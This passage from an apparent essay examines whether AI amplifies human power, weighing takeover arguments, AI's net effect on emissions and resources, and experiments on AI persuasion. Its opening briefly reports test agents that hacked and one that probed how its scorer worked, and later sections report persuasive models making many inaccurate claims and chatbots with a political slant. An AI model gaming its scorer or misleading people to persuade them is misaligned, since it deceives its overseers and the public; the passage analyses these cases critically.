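The incidents are much weaker evidence for a takeover. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking, so their hacking is less surprising than an accounting program's would be. People made the mistakes in setting up Anthropic's tests. Trying to learn how a scorer works is a distorted way of pursuing a goal that people set, much like the hunger agency that meets its target by ruining the soil. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it moved to contain the agents. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, evidence for one step doesn't support the whole chain, and nothing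 in these cases shows that the agents had long-term aims or could have resisted a determined attempt to shut them down.

### More power over nature, less over institutions

People could gain power over nature through AI while losing power over the institutions that use it. Kulveit and colleagues claim that where economies and governments already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively. This is very close to the amplifier argument. A fishing company run mostly by software could find the last shoals faster than any skipper, and it would have fewer people in a position to object.

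This account also suggests why nature has fared worse than people. Institutions need workers, taxpayers and customers, so they have had to treat them reasonably well. Fish can't strike or vote, and fleets fished out the cod they depended on. Ecosystems have relied on people who cared about or needed them and had enough influence to protect them. If those people lose their influence, nature loses much of its protection. Lovelock's hope that machines would look after the forests in their own interest would then matter much more.

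The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, whom Bales quotes, connected power over nature with power over people much as Lewis did. Someone who poisons a forest or plants one decides what later generations will have to live with. An AI system that reshapes land, rivers or the climate would have that kind of power over people without giving them orders.

In the simple model of harm used earlier, doubling capability raised harm from 24 to 48 as long as people's goals and their ability to prevent damage stayed the same. If people lose influence over institutions, both could get worse. Suppose the harmful share rises from 30 to 40 percent and the share that nobody prevents or repairs rises from 80 to 90 percent. Harm is then 200 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 72, three times the starting level. These numbers are invented to illustrate how losing influence could multiply the harm from added power.

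They can also conflict over remedies. A government could use AI to watch every factory and fishing boat, which would help with overreach. But it would then need fewer inspectors and less cooperation from the public, and it would know far more about everyone. Hagens wants public rules that can enforce limits on AI, and calls for treaties like those on nuclear weapons. Kulveit and colleagues would ask what would still make a government with that much power answer to its citizens.

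## Does AI increase the total pressure on ecosystems?

AI affects ecosystems in at least three ways. Data centres use electricity, water and metals. Companies use AI to extract more oil, ore, crops and fish. Engineers and conservationists use it to reduce waste and spot damage sooner. The amounts data centres use are fairly well known and still small. The other two effects are probably larger, but nearly all the figures for them come from models, so any estimate of AI's net effect depends a lot on what the modellers assumed.

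### What AI itself uses

The International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published this April, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, roughly 3 percent of world demand, though that depends on how many of the planned data centres companies finish and fill. Much of the electricity still goes to ordinary computing such as email and banking, but use in data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50 percent last year, against 17 percent for all data centres.

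The IEA also expects the emissions from powering data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. All energy use releases about 38 billion tonnes a year, so data centres account for less than half a percent of the total.

Alex de Vries-Gao, who researches the environmental effects of computing, tried to estimate AI's footprint separately from that of other computing. He put its 2025 emissions at 33 million to 80 million tonnes of CO2 and its water use at 313 billion to 765 billion litres. The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose what their AI uses. The lower figures are from Particle's *AI's 2025 Emissions May Match New York City*, and the upper figures are from the Irish Examiner's *AI boom has released same amount of CO2 in 2025*.

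Even the higher water figure is only about 0.02 percent of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year, mostly for farming. Amodei is therefore right that water use isn't a serious problem for the world as a whole. But it can be a serious problem locally if a data centre opens near a town whose aquifer is already falling.

Data centres also need metals, above all copper. A common industry figure is about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. If companies built 100 gigawatts of data centres in five years, they would need 2.7 million tonnes, a little over 2 percent of what the world's mines produce in that time. As with water, this is a small share of the total, and the damage falls on the places next to the mines.

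The United States could push emissions well above the IEA's projection. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a projection that gas plants for data centres will raise emissions from American power stations by 20 percent. Two of the plants, both in West Texas, could together generate more than 10 gigawatts, enough for New York City on a hot summer day. American power stations release about 1.4 billion tonnes a year, so the increase would be close to 300 million tonnes, more than the IEA expects data centres to add worldwide by 2035. The gap is probably mainly because companies announce more plants than they build. Satellite images show that construction has started on only about a fifth of the American projects to put gas plants on data-centre sites. Even so, emissions are rising. Microsoft's rose by 25 percent in 2025, according to Fortune's *Carbon Emissions* page. Sierra Club's *The Hidden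 AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, expects fossil fuels to meet most of the new demand under current policy.

John Sterman, who studies complex systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used En-ROADS, a simulator for testing climate policies, to estimate the effect on the climate. Emissions from AI and data centres would add about a tenth of a degree Celsius of warming by 2100, according to MIT Sloan. That warming would be harmful, but critics who consider only data centres leave out most of what AI could do to ecosystems.

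### Oil, ore, crops and fish

Oil companies used powerful computers long before chatbots existed. They ran 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. Software helps them turn echoes from underground into maps of the rock, choose where to drill, and keep old wells running.

In 2017 the IEA estimated that digital technology in general, including better sensors and reservoir models, could cut production costs by 10 to 20 percent and increase technically recoverable oil and gas by about 5 percent, the trade publication UGcenter reported at the time. In 2025 the IEA estimated that AI could cut the cost of deepwater projects by up to 10 percent.

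The consultancy Wood Mackenzie went much further last year in Latham and Marnell's *How AI can unlock an extra trillion barrels of oil*. The claim rests on software that matches each oil field with the fields most like it and estimates how much more oil it would yield if its operators did as well. If every field performed like the top quarter of its peers, companies would recover an average of 34 percent of the oil in the ground and gain 470 billion barrels. If they matched the very best, they would recover 41 percent and gain over a trillion, according to the newsletter Cleantech Clarity. Energi Media's *A trillion more barrels of oil* points out that burning a trillion barrels would release about 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than eleven years of the world's current energy emissions.

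But the software only identifies fields that could produce more. Nobody will pay for the extra wells if the oil costs more to produce than it sells for, so the trillion barrels are a high upper limit.

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, says it pumps about 30 percent less gas down wells to lift the oil when software adjusts them automatically, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. This saves gas and makes it cheaper to keep the wells going. AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists, cautions that producers haven't used today's AI for long enough to know what a typical result is. Rystad Energy and McKinsey, which both sell advice to oil companies, differ widely in their forecasts of AI's value. Rystad's *Digital and AI in upstream oil and gas* forecasts nearly $500 billion for producers over the five years to 2030, about equally from lower costs and higher output. McKinsey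 estimates a potential $230 billion every year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *AI could unlock $230 billion in annual upstream oil and gas value*.

*AI-Driven Productivity Gains Enable More CO₂ Emissions than They Avoid* (2026), published this August in *npj Climate Action*, is the first attempt to estimate the emissions that result from these gains. It uses a model of the world's energy economy in which AI makes both fossil fuel and renewable energy producers more productive. In the model, cheaper renewables reduce fossil fuel use, but cheaper oil and gas increase it by more. AI therefore adds a net 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 1.2 to 4.8 percent of energy emissions in 2024. Renewable producers would have to adopt AI at least four times as fast as fossil fuel producers to prevent a net increase.

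Will and Holly Alpine, who led the study, left Microsoft in 2024 because of its work for oil companies and have campaigned on the issue since, according to Grist. They worked with researchers at Purdue University, and the paper passed peer review. But they were arguing for this conclusion before they published a model that supports it, so an independent check of the result would be useful.

As a rough check, suppose AI cuts the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 percent, and that a 1 percent rise in price leads producers to supply half a percent more and customers to buy half a percent less. The price then falls by 5 percent and people burn 2.5 percent more oil and gas. These fuels release about 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the increase is 0.5 billion tonnes, near the bottom of the study's range. To reach the top of the range, 1.8 billion tonnes, AI would have to cut costs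 by more than a third on these assumptions. This calculation leaves out the oil-exporting countries that limit their output to keep prices up, and the cases where cheap gas replaces dirtier coal. An increase of around half a billion tonnes therefore looks plausible if the cost savings happen, while 1.8 billion looks extreme.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calculates that the study's result is 3.3 to 13.3 times the emissions of today's data centres. With the 175 million tonnes that the IEA's projection implies, it would be about 3 to 10 times. Either way, oil and gas customers could affect the climate more than the data centres that serve them.

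Mining companies use AI in a similar way. KoBold Metals, an American company, uses machine learning to decide where to drill, and in 2024 it announced that a deposit at Mingomba in Zambia was large and rich in copper. Geologists already knew about the deposit, so AI may mainly have sped up the work. Copper is also harder to judge than oil, because power lines and wind turbines need it.

Drones and cameras make it possible to spray only the weeds, which cuts pesticide use per field. María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* that most small farmers have no access to such machines, so large single-crop farms, which already depend on heavy spraying, would take over more land. The mechanism is plausible, but she does not estimate the size of the effect.

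Tuna fleets leave floating rafts in the open ocean to attract fish, with buoys attached that send sonar readings by satellite. Researchers in Spain have trained a system called Tun-AI to estimate from these readings how much tuna is below each buoy. Scientists could use it to estimate the size of the stock, and skippers could use it to avoid empty rafts. In the fishing model used earlier, avoiding empty rafts raises the share of fish caught each year, and the effect on the stock depends on whether anyone limits the catch.

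### Grids, materials and satellites

The IEA's best-known estimate of AI's benefits is that wide use of existing tools could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Five percent of today's emissions is about 1.9 billion tonnes. Light industry, such as electronics manufacturing, could save 8 percent of its energy. Power companies could send up to 175 gigawatts more through existing lines by using software that monitors the weather and the load to calculate when a line can safely carry extra. That would help them connect wind and solar farms without waiting years for new pylons.

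The IEA called this a case rather than a forecast, and the case assumes that companies overcome many of their current obstacles. This year's update finds that many remain. Energy companies lack people with digital skills, and open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity use. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of data centres and the reforms needed to support it. AI is therefore already adding to energy demand, while many of the savings are delayed by problems such as the shortage of skilled staff.

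*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. Its lead author, the British economist Nicholas Stern, wrote the British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change. The paper estimates that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions in power, food and transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, while its electricity use would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion. The comparison looks cautious in setting benefits from only three sectors against all of AI's electricity use, but it counts no other costs. The World Economic Forum's article on the estimates, *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025), says that they leave out possible rebound effects and that market forces alone are unlikely to steer AI towards climate action. The estimates describe what AI could do if people set out to use it for this purpose.

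AI could also help inventors. Energy technologies have taken over 30 years on average to go from invention to first commercial sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. Chemists have made less than 0.01 percent of the possible perovskites, a family of crystals that could make solar panels cheaper, and software can suggest which ones to try next. If AI halved both delays, a material invented today would reach the mass market around 2050, so the effect could be large but would come after 2035.

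Conservationists have better evidence because some of them have compared places with and without a tool. Fanny Moffette and her colleagues studied free satellite alerts of forest clearing in 22 tropical countries from 2011 to 2018. In Africa, the chance of deforestation fell by 18 percent where people had subscribed to the alerts, but the researchers found no such effect on the other continents. The alerts came from fairly simple machine learning, and they worked only where somebody acted on them.

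Brazil shows the same thing over a longer period. Its space agency began sending frequent satellite alerts to enforcement officers in 2004. Yearly clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from about 27,800 square kilometres that year to about 4,600 in 2012. With the satellites still working, clearing rose to about 13,000 in 2021, under a president who had weakened enforcement, and had halved by 2024 under his successor.

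Pérez-Ortiz adds that environmental research with AI relies heavily on satellite images, because they are plentiful, and neglects things like soil health that are hard to observe by satellite. Better monitoring may therefore protect forests sooner than it protects soil life.

The table compares the main climate estimates, in billions of tonnes a year. The figures for 2035 are all projections.

| Effect | Source | Tonnes a year (billions) | Kind of figure |
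|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, now | IEA | about +0.18 | Implied by its projection for 2035 |
| All data centres, 2035 | IEA | +0.35 | Projection |
| AI's electricity use, 2035 | Stern and colleagues | +0.4 to +1.6 | Projection |
| AI in fossil fuels and renewables, net | *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Enable More CO₂ Emissions than They Avoid* | +0.47 to +1.8 | Model scenario |
| Existing AI tools, widely used, 2035 | IEA | about −1.9 | Scenario, at today's level of emissions |
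| Power, food and transport, 2035 | Stern and colleagues | −3.2 to −5.4 | Scenario |

Adding up this column would count some savings twice. The fossil fuel study has already subtracted some of the renewable gains that the other studies count, and Stern's group and the IEA both include some of the same power-sector savings. The figures also leave out most of the effects of things getting cheaper.

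### Rebound

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that better steam engines had not reduced Britain's use of coal. Engines that burned less coal were cheaper to run, so people found many more uses for them. Economists now call the share of an expected saving lost to this extra use the rebound effect. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, greater efficiency raises total use, an outcome known as backfire or the Jevons paradox.

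The basic arithmetic is short. Suppose engineers make a service, such as lighting, *n* times as efficient, and its price falls in step to 1/*n* of what it was. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 0.3, a 1 percent fall in price leads people to buy about 0.3 percent more. If *e* stays constant, people buy n^e times as much light. Each unit of light now needs only 1/*n* as much electricity, so total electricity use changes by this factor:

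n^e × 1/n = n^(e−1)

The table gives the results when efficiency doubles. Without any rebound, electricity use would fall by half.

| Elasticity *e* | Change in use of the service | Change in use of the resource | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | +23% | −38% | 23% |
| 0.7 | +62% | −19% | 62% |
| 1.0 | +100% | none | 100% |
| 1.2 | +130% | +15% | 130% |

The outcome depends on whether *e* is above or below 1. It tends to be low for things people already have enough of. For example, few households in rich countries would light their kitchens for longer if electricity got cheaper. It tends to be high for things people want but can't yet afford, which is why Jevons found the effect in the early decades of steam power.

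AI's total energy use is currently rising even though each task needs less energy. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity used by AI data centres rose by half in 2025. If price had been the only influence, the price elasticity of demand, *e*, would have been about 1.18, since 10^0.18 is about 1.5. But 1.18 is not a true elasticity, because people also started giving AI new and much heavier jobs, such as making videos and working as agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple question. According to MIT Sloan, Sterman found that even a fourfold cut in the energy AI needs would barely reduce warming without new climate policy, because people would use more AI.

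Most services are less prone to backfire than the formula suggests, because energy is only part of their cost. If fuel makes up a third of the cost of a delivery, doubling fuel efficiency lowers that cost by only a sixth. Even with an elasticity of 1.2, deliveries rise by about 24 percent and fuel use falls by 38 percent.

AI also changes the other two-thirds of the cost, and Lent's case is stronger here than in his own example of an engineer saving materials. Much of what AI saves is labour. If a computer replaces the driver, deliveries get cheaper and customers order more of them, but each one burns as much fuel as before. Total fuel use goes up because there is no fuel saving to offset the rebound. Someone who studies only the energy efficiency of AI tools will miss this effect.

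Self-driving cars can cut emissions per mile while increasing the number of miles driven. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which automation reduces a car's operating emissions by 21 percent on average through smoother driving. A 27 percent increase in driving would cancel that saving, since 1 ÷ 0.79 is about 1.27. People accept longer commutes when they can read or sleep on the way, and estimates of the increase in driving run from 2 to 47 percent. One estimate that includes manufacturing is that self-driving electric cars cause about 8 percent more emissions than ordinary electric cars. Whether driving in a given city rises by more or less than 27 percent may depend on local policies such as parking charges.

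### Fifty years of better materials

Lent makes a much stronger claim about rebound, that firms always turn efficiency into more production. He writes that this has proved true for "virtually every material efficiency improvement studied over a fifty-year period", but doesn't name the research. The closest match is Magee and Devezas's *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), which New Atlas summarised at the time with the words "in almost all cases".

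Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and Tessaleno Devezas ran two tests. In the first, they took price and production records for 57 technologies: 40 chemicals and metals, 13 energy technologies and 4 kinds of computer hardware. They treated the yearly fall in price as the yearly fall in the material needed for the same function. With their definitions, the test comes down to this sum:

growth in material use = population growth + growth in output − rate of improvement

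Memory chips improved extremely fast, but output grew faster, so material use rose by 2 + 60 − 44 = 18 percent a year. Material use rose in all 57 cases.

This test has several weaknesses. A falling price is a poor measure of how much material a product contains, because a factory can also lower the price by saving on wages. The records for the 40 chemicals and metals end by 1972, during a long industrial boom. Solar panels and wind turbines count as failures because the world built more of them, although building more of them is how countries replace coal. The test probably shouldn't add population growth separately, because output already grows when there are more buyers. Hard disks and transistors fail only because of the extra 2 percent for population, since their output grew exactly as fast as the technology improved. Without that 2 percent, material use in those two cases would be flat,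 though it still wouldn't fall in any of the 57.

Magee and Devezas knew that old records were a problem, so their second test looked at the use of 69 materials from 1960 to 2010, which fits the fifty years in Lent's sentence. Use fell for only six: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, thallium, tellurium and wool.

So Lent is right that the world used more of nearly every material over those fifty years, while technology kept improving. But the study can't show his further claim that firms turned the improvements into more production. World population and average income both more than doubled over the period. Without the improvements, people might have used even more material, or might have bought less. Magee and Devezas discuss this problem for silicon. If a transistor from 2005 had needed as much silicon as one from 1968, silicon use would have grown at least 100,000 times as much, but they call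 the comparison misleading because nobody would have bought so many transistors.

The six exceptions are evidence against the word "inevitably", which Lent also uses. Governments restricted asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium because they were poisonous, and their use fell. Wool supports Lent's argument better, since synthetic fibres replaced it and their use grew far more than wool's fell.

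Magee drew a more limited conclusion than Lent. According to MIT, his response to optimists who think technological change will fix the environment was that his results suggest "probably not". His paper says that technological improvement doesn't automatically reduce material use, but it leaves open the possibility that laws or entirely new technologies that use different resources could reduce it.

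### Rebound and decoupling across whole economies

Economists have also tried to measure rebound across whole economies, including the energy used when people spend the money saved on energy elsewhere. A 2009 review by Steve Sorrell concluded that nobody could say whether backfire was common. The energy economist David Stern, who is not part of Nicholas Stern's group, reviewed the research in Stern (2020) and found no definitive estimate but some evidence that the effect is large. In 2021 Paul Brockway, Sorrell and others concluded from 33 studies that economy-wide rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings. The same year, David Stern, Stephan Bruns and Alessio Moneta estimated that rebound in the United States reaches around 100 percent within a few years.

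These numbers weaken the case for relying on efficiency alone. If half of the savings in the IEA's scenario disappeared, AI would avoid under a billion tonnes rather than 1.9 billion. But a rebound of 60 percent still leaves 40 percent of the expected saving, whereas Lent claims that efficiency always leads to more use.

The world as a whole looks more like Lent's version. *The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund, reports that resource efficiency and total resource use have risen together throughout history, and that new energy sources have mostly added to the old ones instead of replacing them. That is a correlation, and growing incomes could have caused both. The world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and now extracts more than 100 billion a year, while its economy has grown about fivefold. Economists call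 this relative decoupling, in which resource use grows more slowly than output. Absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls, is what matters for ecosystems.

Some countries have cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew. Klaus Hubacek and his colleagues (2021) found that 32 of 116 countries did so between 2015 and 2018, and 23 still did when the emissions from making imported goods were counted. Britain has roughly halved the greenhouse gases it emits at home since 1990, while its economy grew by about four-fifths, and it closed its last coal power station in 2024. But emissions are falling too slowly. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023) studied 11 rich countries that had cut emissions while growing, and found that at the pace they had managed, they would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent.

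Laws can also stop a rebound. If efficiency halves the cost of driving and a government raises fuel tax until a mile costs as much as before, drivers have no reason to drive more, and none of the fuel savings are lost. A cap on emissions works similarly, because a factory that wants to emit more has to buy a permit from one that will emit less. AI would then change which factories emit, but total emissions would stay under the cap.

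### Evidence that would settle the sign

AI could either raise or lower world energy use, based on the IEA's figures. The IEA estimates that AI could speed up economic growth enough to add 1 to 4 percent to energy demand in 2035, depending on how widely people use it. Known AI tools could save about 3 percent, and the growth in data centres' electricity use up to 2030 adds about 0.4 percent. The table combines these figures to show the change in world energy use for rebounds of different sizes.

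| Share of the savings lost to rebound | If growth adds 1% | If growth adds 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6% | +1.4% |
| Half | −0.1% | +2.9% |
| All | +1.4% | +4.4% |

This is a rough calculation. The dates don't quite match, and some of the extra growth is itself a kind of rebound, so the middle and bottom rows may count part of it twice. Even so, AI clearly lowers energy use only if it adds little to growth and most of the savings remain after rebound. Sterman's simulation also shows a large effect from growth. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25 percent bigger, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6 degrees Celsius, an increase three times the direct effect of data centres. The IEA says energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than any growth AI causes. A world with mostly clean electricity could use 3 percent more energy and do less damage to the climate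 than today.

Better data on data centres would narrow the smallest of these uncertainties, but it would help more to know what happens in companies that adopt AI. Oil fields are a good case, because operators report their output and adopt new software at different times. Researchers could check whether fields with the software produce more oil, or stay open longer, than similar fields without it. In factories, they would need to measure total energy use, since a factory can use less energy per product but more overall if it makes far more products.

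Comparing companies would still miss the rebound through prices. If one airline saves fuel, oil gets slightly cheaper for everyone, including the airlines in the comparison group, so researchers also need to compare whole regions or countries. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes a study of the United States that does this. The study used the growth of jobs such as software development and data science to measure where companies adopted AI, mapped more than 2,000 data centres and the power stations near them, and matched both with detailed records of local carbon dioxide emissions. This is the right kind of study, but it covers cloud computing and early AI, before companies could hand work to agents. No comparison of regions will capture the effect of a fall in the world price of oil, so researchers will always need a model to estimate it.

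Most of this research is also about carbon. Climate is only one of the seven planetary boundaries that people have crossed, and farming is the main cause of several others, including land use and nitrogen. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate of AI's net effect on any of these. Livestock and their feed take up about three-quarters of the world's farmland, so if AI helped food companies make substitutes that people preferred to beef, it could free more land than any improvement to the power grid. So far, though, American sales of plant-based meat have been falling for several years. Fisheries would be a good place to start measuring AI's effects, because scientists already estimate many fish stocks every year and fleets adopt fish-finding software at different times.

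## Does AI's command of language give its owners power over opinion?

Opinion is easier to measure than fish stocks, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after they talk to an AI. Whether AI can change opinions is important to the amplifier argument because people coordinate and rule one another mostly through language, and on Lazar's test, changing someone's beliefs is a way of having power over them. A tool that argues well therefore adds to power over people more directly than a better drill or trawler does.

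### Laws, money and gods

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the boldest version of this claim in his 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He argues that human rights, gods and money exist because people tell stories about them and write rules for them. More than 90 percent of money isn't even paper, and it gets its value from the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell. A machine that writes better than most people could therefore influence all of these things at once. Harari imagines AI writing scriptures for new cults, arguing about abortion with people who think they are talking to a person, and becoming a single "oracle" that people consult instead of newspapers. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he went further in Davos in January 2026, arguing that AI will take over everything made of words,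 including laws, books and religions.

Harari moves too quickly from AI's skill at writing to the power to rule. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that some sentences perform actions, such as "I sentence you to five years", but only when the right person says them in the right setting. A chatbot can draft an excellent statute, but nobody has to obey it until a parliament passes it. Money also depends on more than stories, because governments demand taxes in it and courts enforce debts in it. To rule through language, a machine or its owner would still have to persuade officeholders or be given their authority.

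Harari's point about intimacy is better. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, lost his job after he publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but he is interested that Lemoine risked a well-paid job for a chatbot. Lemoine is only one engineer, though, and experiments can show how much chatbots influence ordinary people.

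### Champion debaters against chatbots

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at Oxford or the British government's AI Security Institute, which paid for the research. In the first three experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system trying to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

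The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to the debaters' speed and message length | about 10 |
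| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the 56, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who started out opposed to a proposal, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human groups.

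AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

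In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with AI for donations to the same charity. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. These were real donations, though giving away part of a pound you have just received from a researcher is easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

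The rules probably held the human persuaders back a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers sending text messages, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better than a champion debater. The experiments are strong evidence that AI beats skilled strangers in typed conversation, but they don't test persuasion face to face.

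### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier study shows which kinds of owner could build such a persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a mass of text, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

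Instructions mattered too. A model moved opinion by 10.6 points when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and by 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models personal details, such as a participant's age, politics and existing views, added less than half a point on average. This weakens the case for selling personally tailored political messages, and gives little support to the fear that AI will win votes by exploiting each voter's psychology.

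The team also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot produced at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

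More persuasive models were usually less accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims look like a by-product of packing in so many claims, much like the side effects Schmachtenberger worries about. A campaign that pays to change minds has little reason to pay for accuracy as well.

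The same ability can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that they had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average compared with people who discussed something neutral, and the drop was just as large two months later. The study did not compare the model with human persuaders. In 2026 Costello and his colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the effect depends on who writes the instructions.

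### From a paid chat to an election

The effects fade considerably. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than the control group when they got another £1 four and a half months later.

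In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If it had kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would have remained after five months. The models and participants were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts. Fading doesn't protect voters much from a campaign that talks to them in the last week before an election, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

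A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found in two survey experiments that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and real campaign adverts when participants had to pay attention. They then bought adverts from Meta, the owner of Facebook, that offered people $1 to chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (under 1 percent) sent the bot more than one message.

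They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each vote it wins, compared with $100 for video adverts. That comparison assumes that the chatbot keeps its whole effect in real life, while a video keeps only 1 percent of the effect measured in a survey. The 1 percent figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. At the median answer, 14 percent, video adverts would cost about $7 a vote, far less than the chatbot.

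Some researchers think people have greatly exaggerated the danger. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers 2023 and 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's population held elections. Commentators had predicted a flood of fake videos and machine-written lies, but according to the review, AI had much less influence than familiar factors such as politicians' own willingness to lie. The review also draws on decades of research into campaigning. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and found tiny effects on turnout.

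This evidence is very strong for adverts and weaker for chatbots. An advert can't answer an objection, and in the 2025 experiments a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short message written by the same model. The review also cites research in 40 countries that found people were good at spotting false news and tended to doubt true news too much. That seems to conflict with the debating experiments, but judging one news story is easier than judging 37 claims in 15 minutes. Campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, which was not the main fear in 2024. The sceptics' best argument is still that most people don't want to spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a chatbot.

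Harari asked his readers to imagine what AI would do to the 2024 American presidential race, and that prediction has not held up well. The first law he suggested, which would require AI to disclose that it is AI, would probably do little to reduce persuasion, though people may still have a right to know what they are talking to. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human.

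### Campaigns, companies and governments

Companies with popular chatbots already have the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company can influence them through its model's defaults, the answers it gives people who haven't asked for a particular slant.

Before the 2024 American election, Yujin Potter and her colleagues tested 18 AI models and found that all of them preferred the Democratic candidate. They then asked 935 registered voters to discuss the candidates with a chatbot that had no instructions to persuade anyone. About a fifth of the Trump supporters backed him less strongly afterwards. Opinions measured straight after a chat are weak evidence about votes, because such changes fade quickly. But a chatbot that people use every day could renew the effect.

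A slight slant in a chatbot's answers could matter in an evenly split electorate like Lazar's. Suppose 100 million people vote, half for each side, and 30 million of them ask a chatbot about the candidates. If its answers lead one in 200 of them to switch to the same side, 150,000 votes move and the margin becomes 300,000, or 0.3 percentage points. That would decide a tied election but very few others. If several popular chatbots lean in different directions, their effects partly cancel out.

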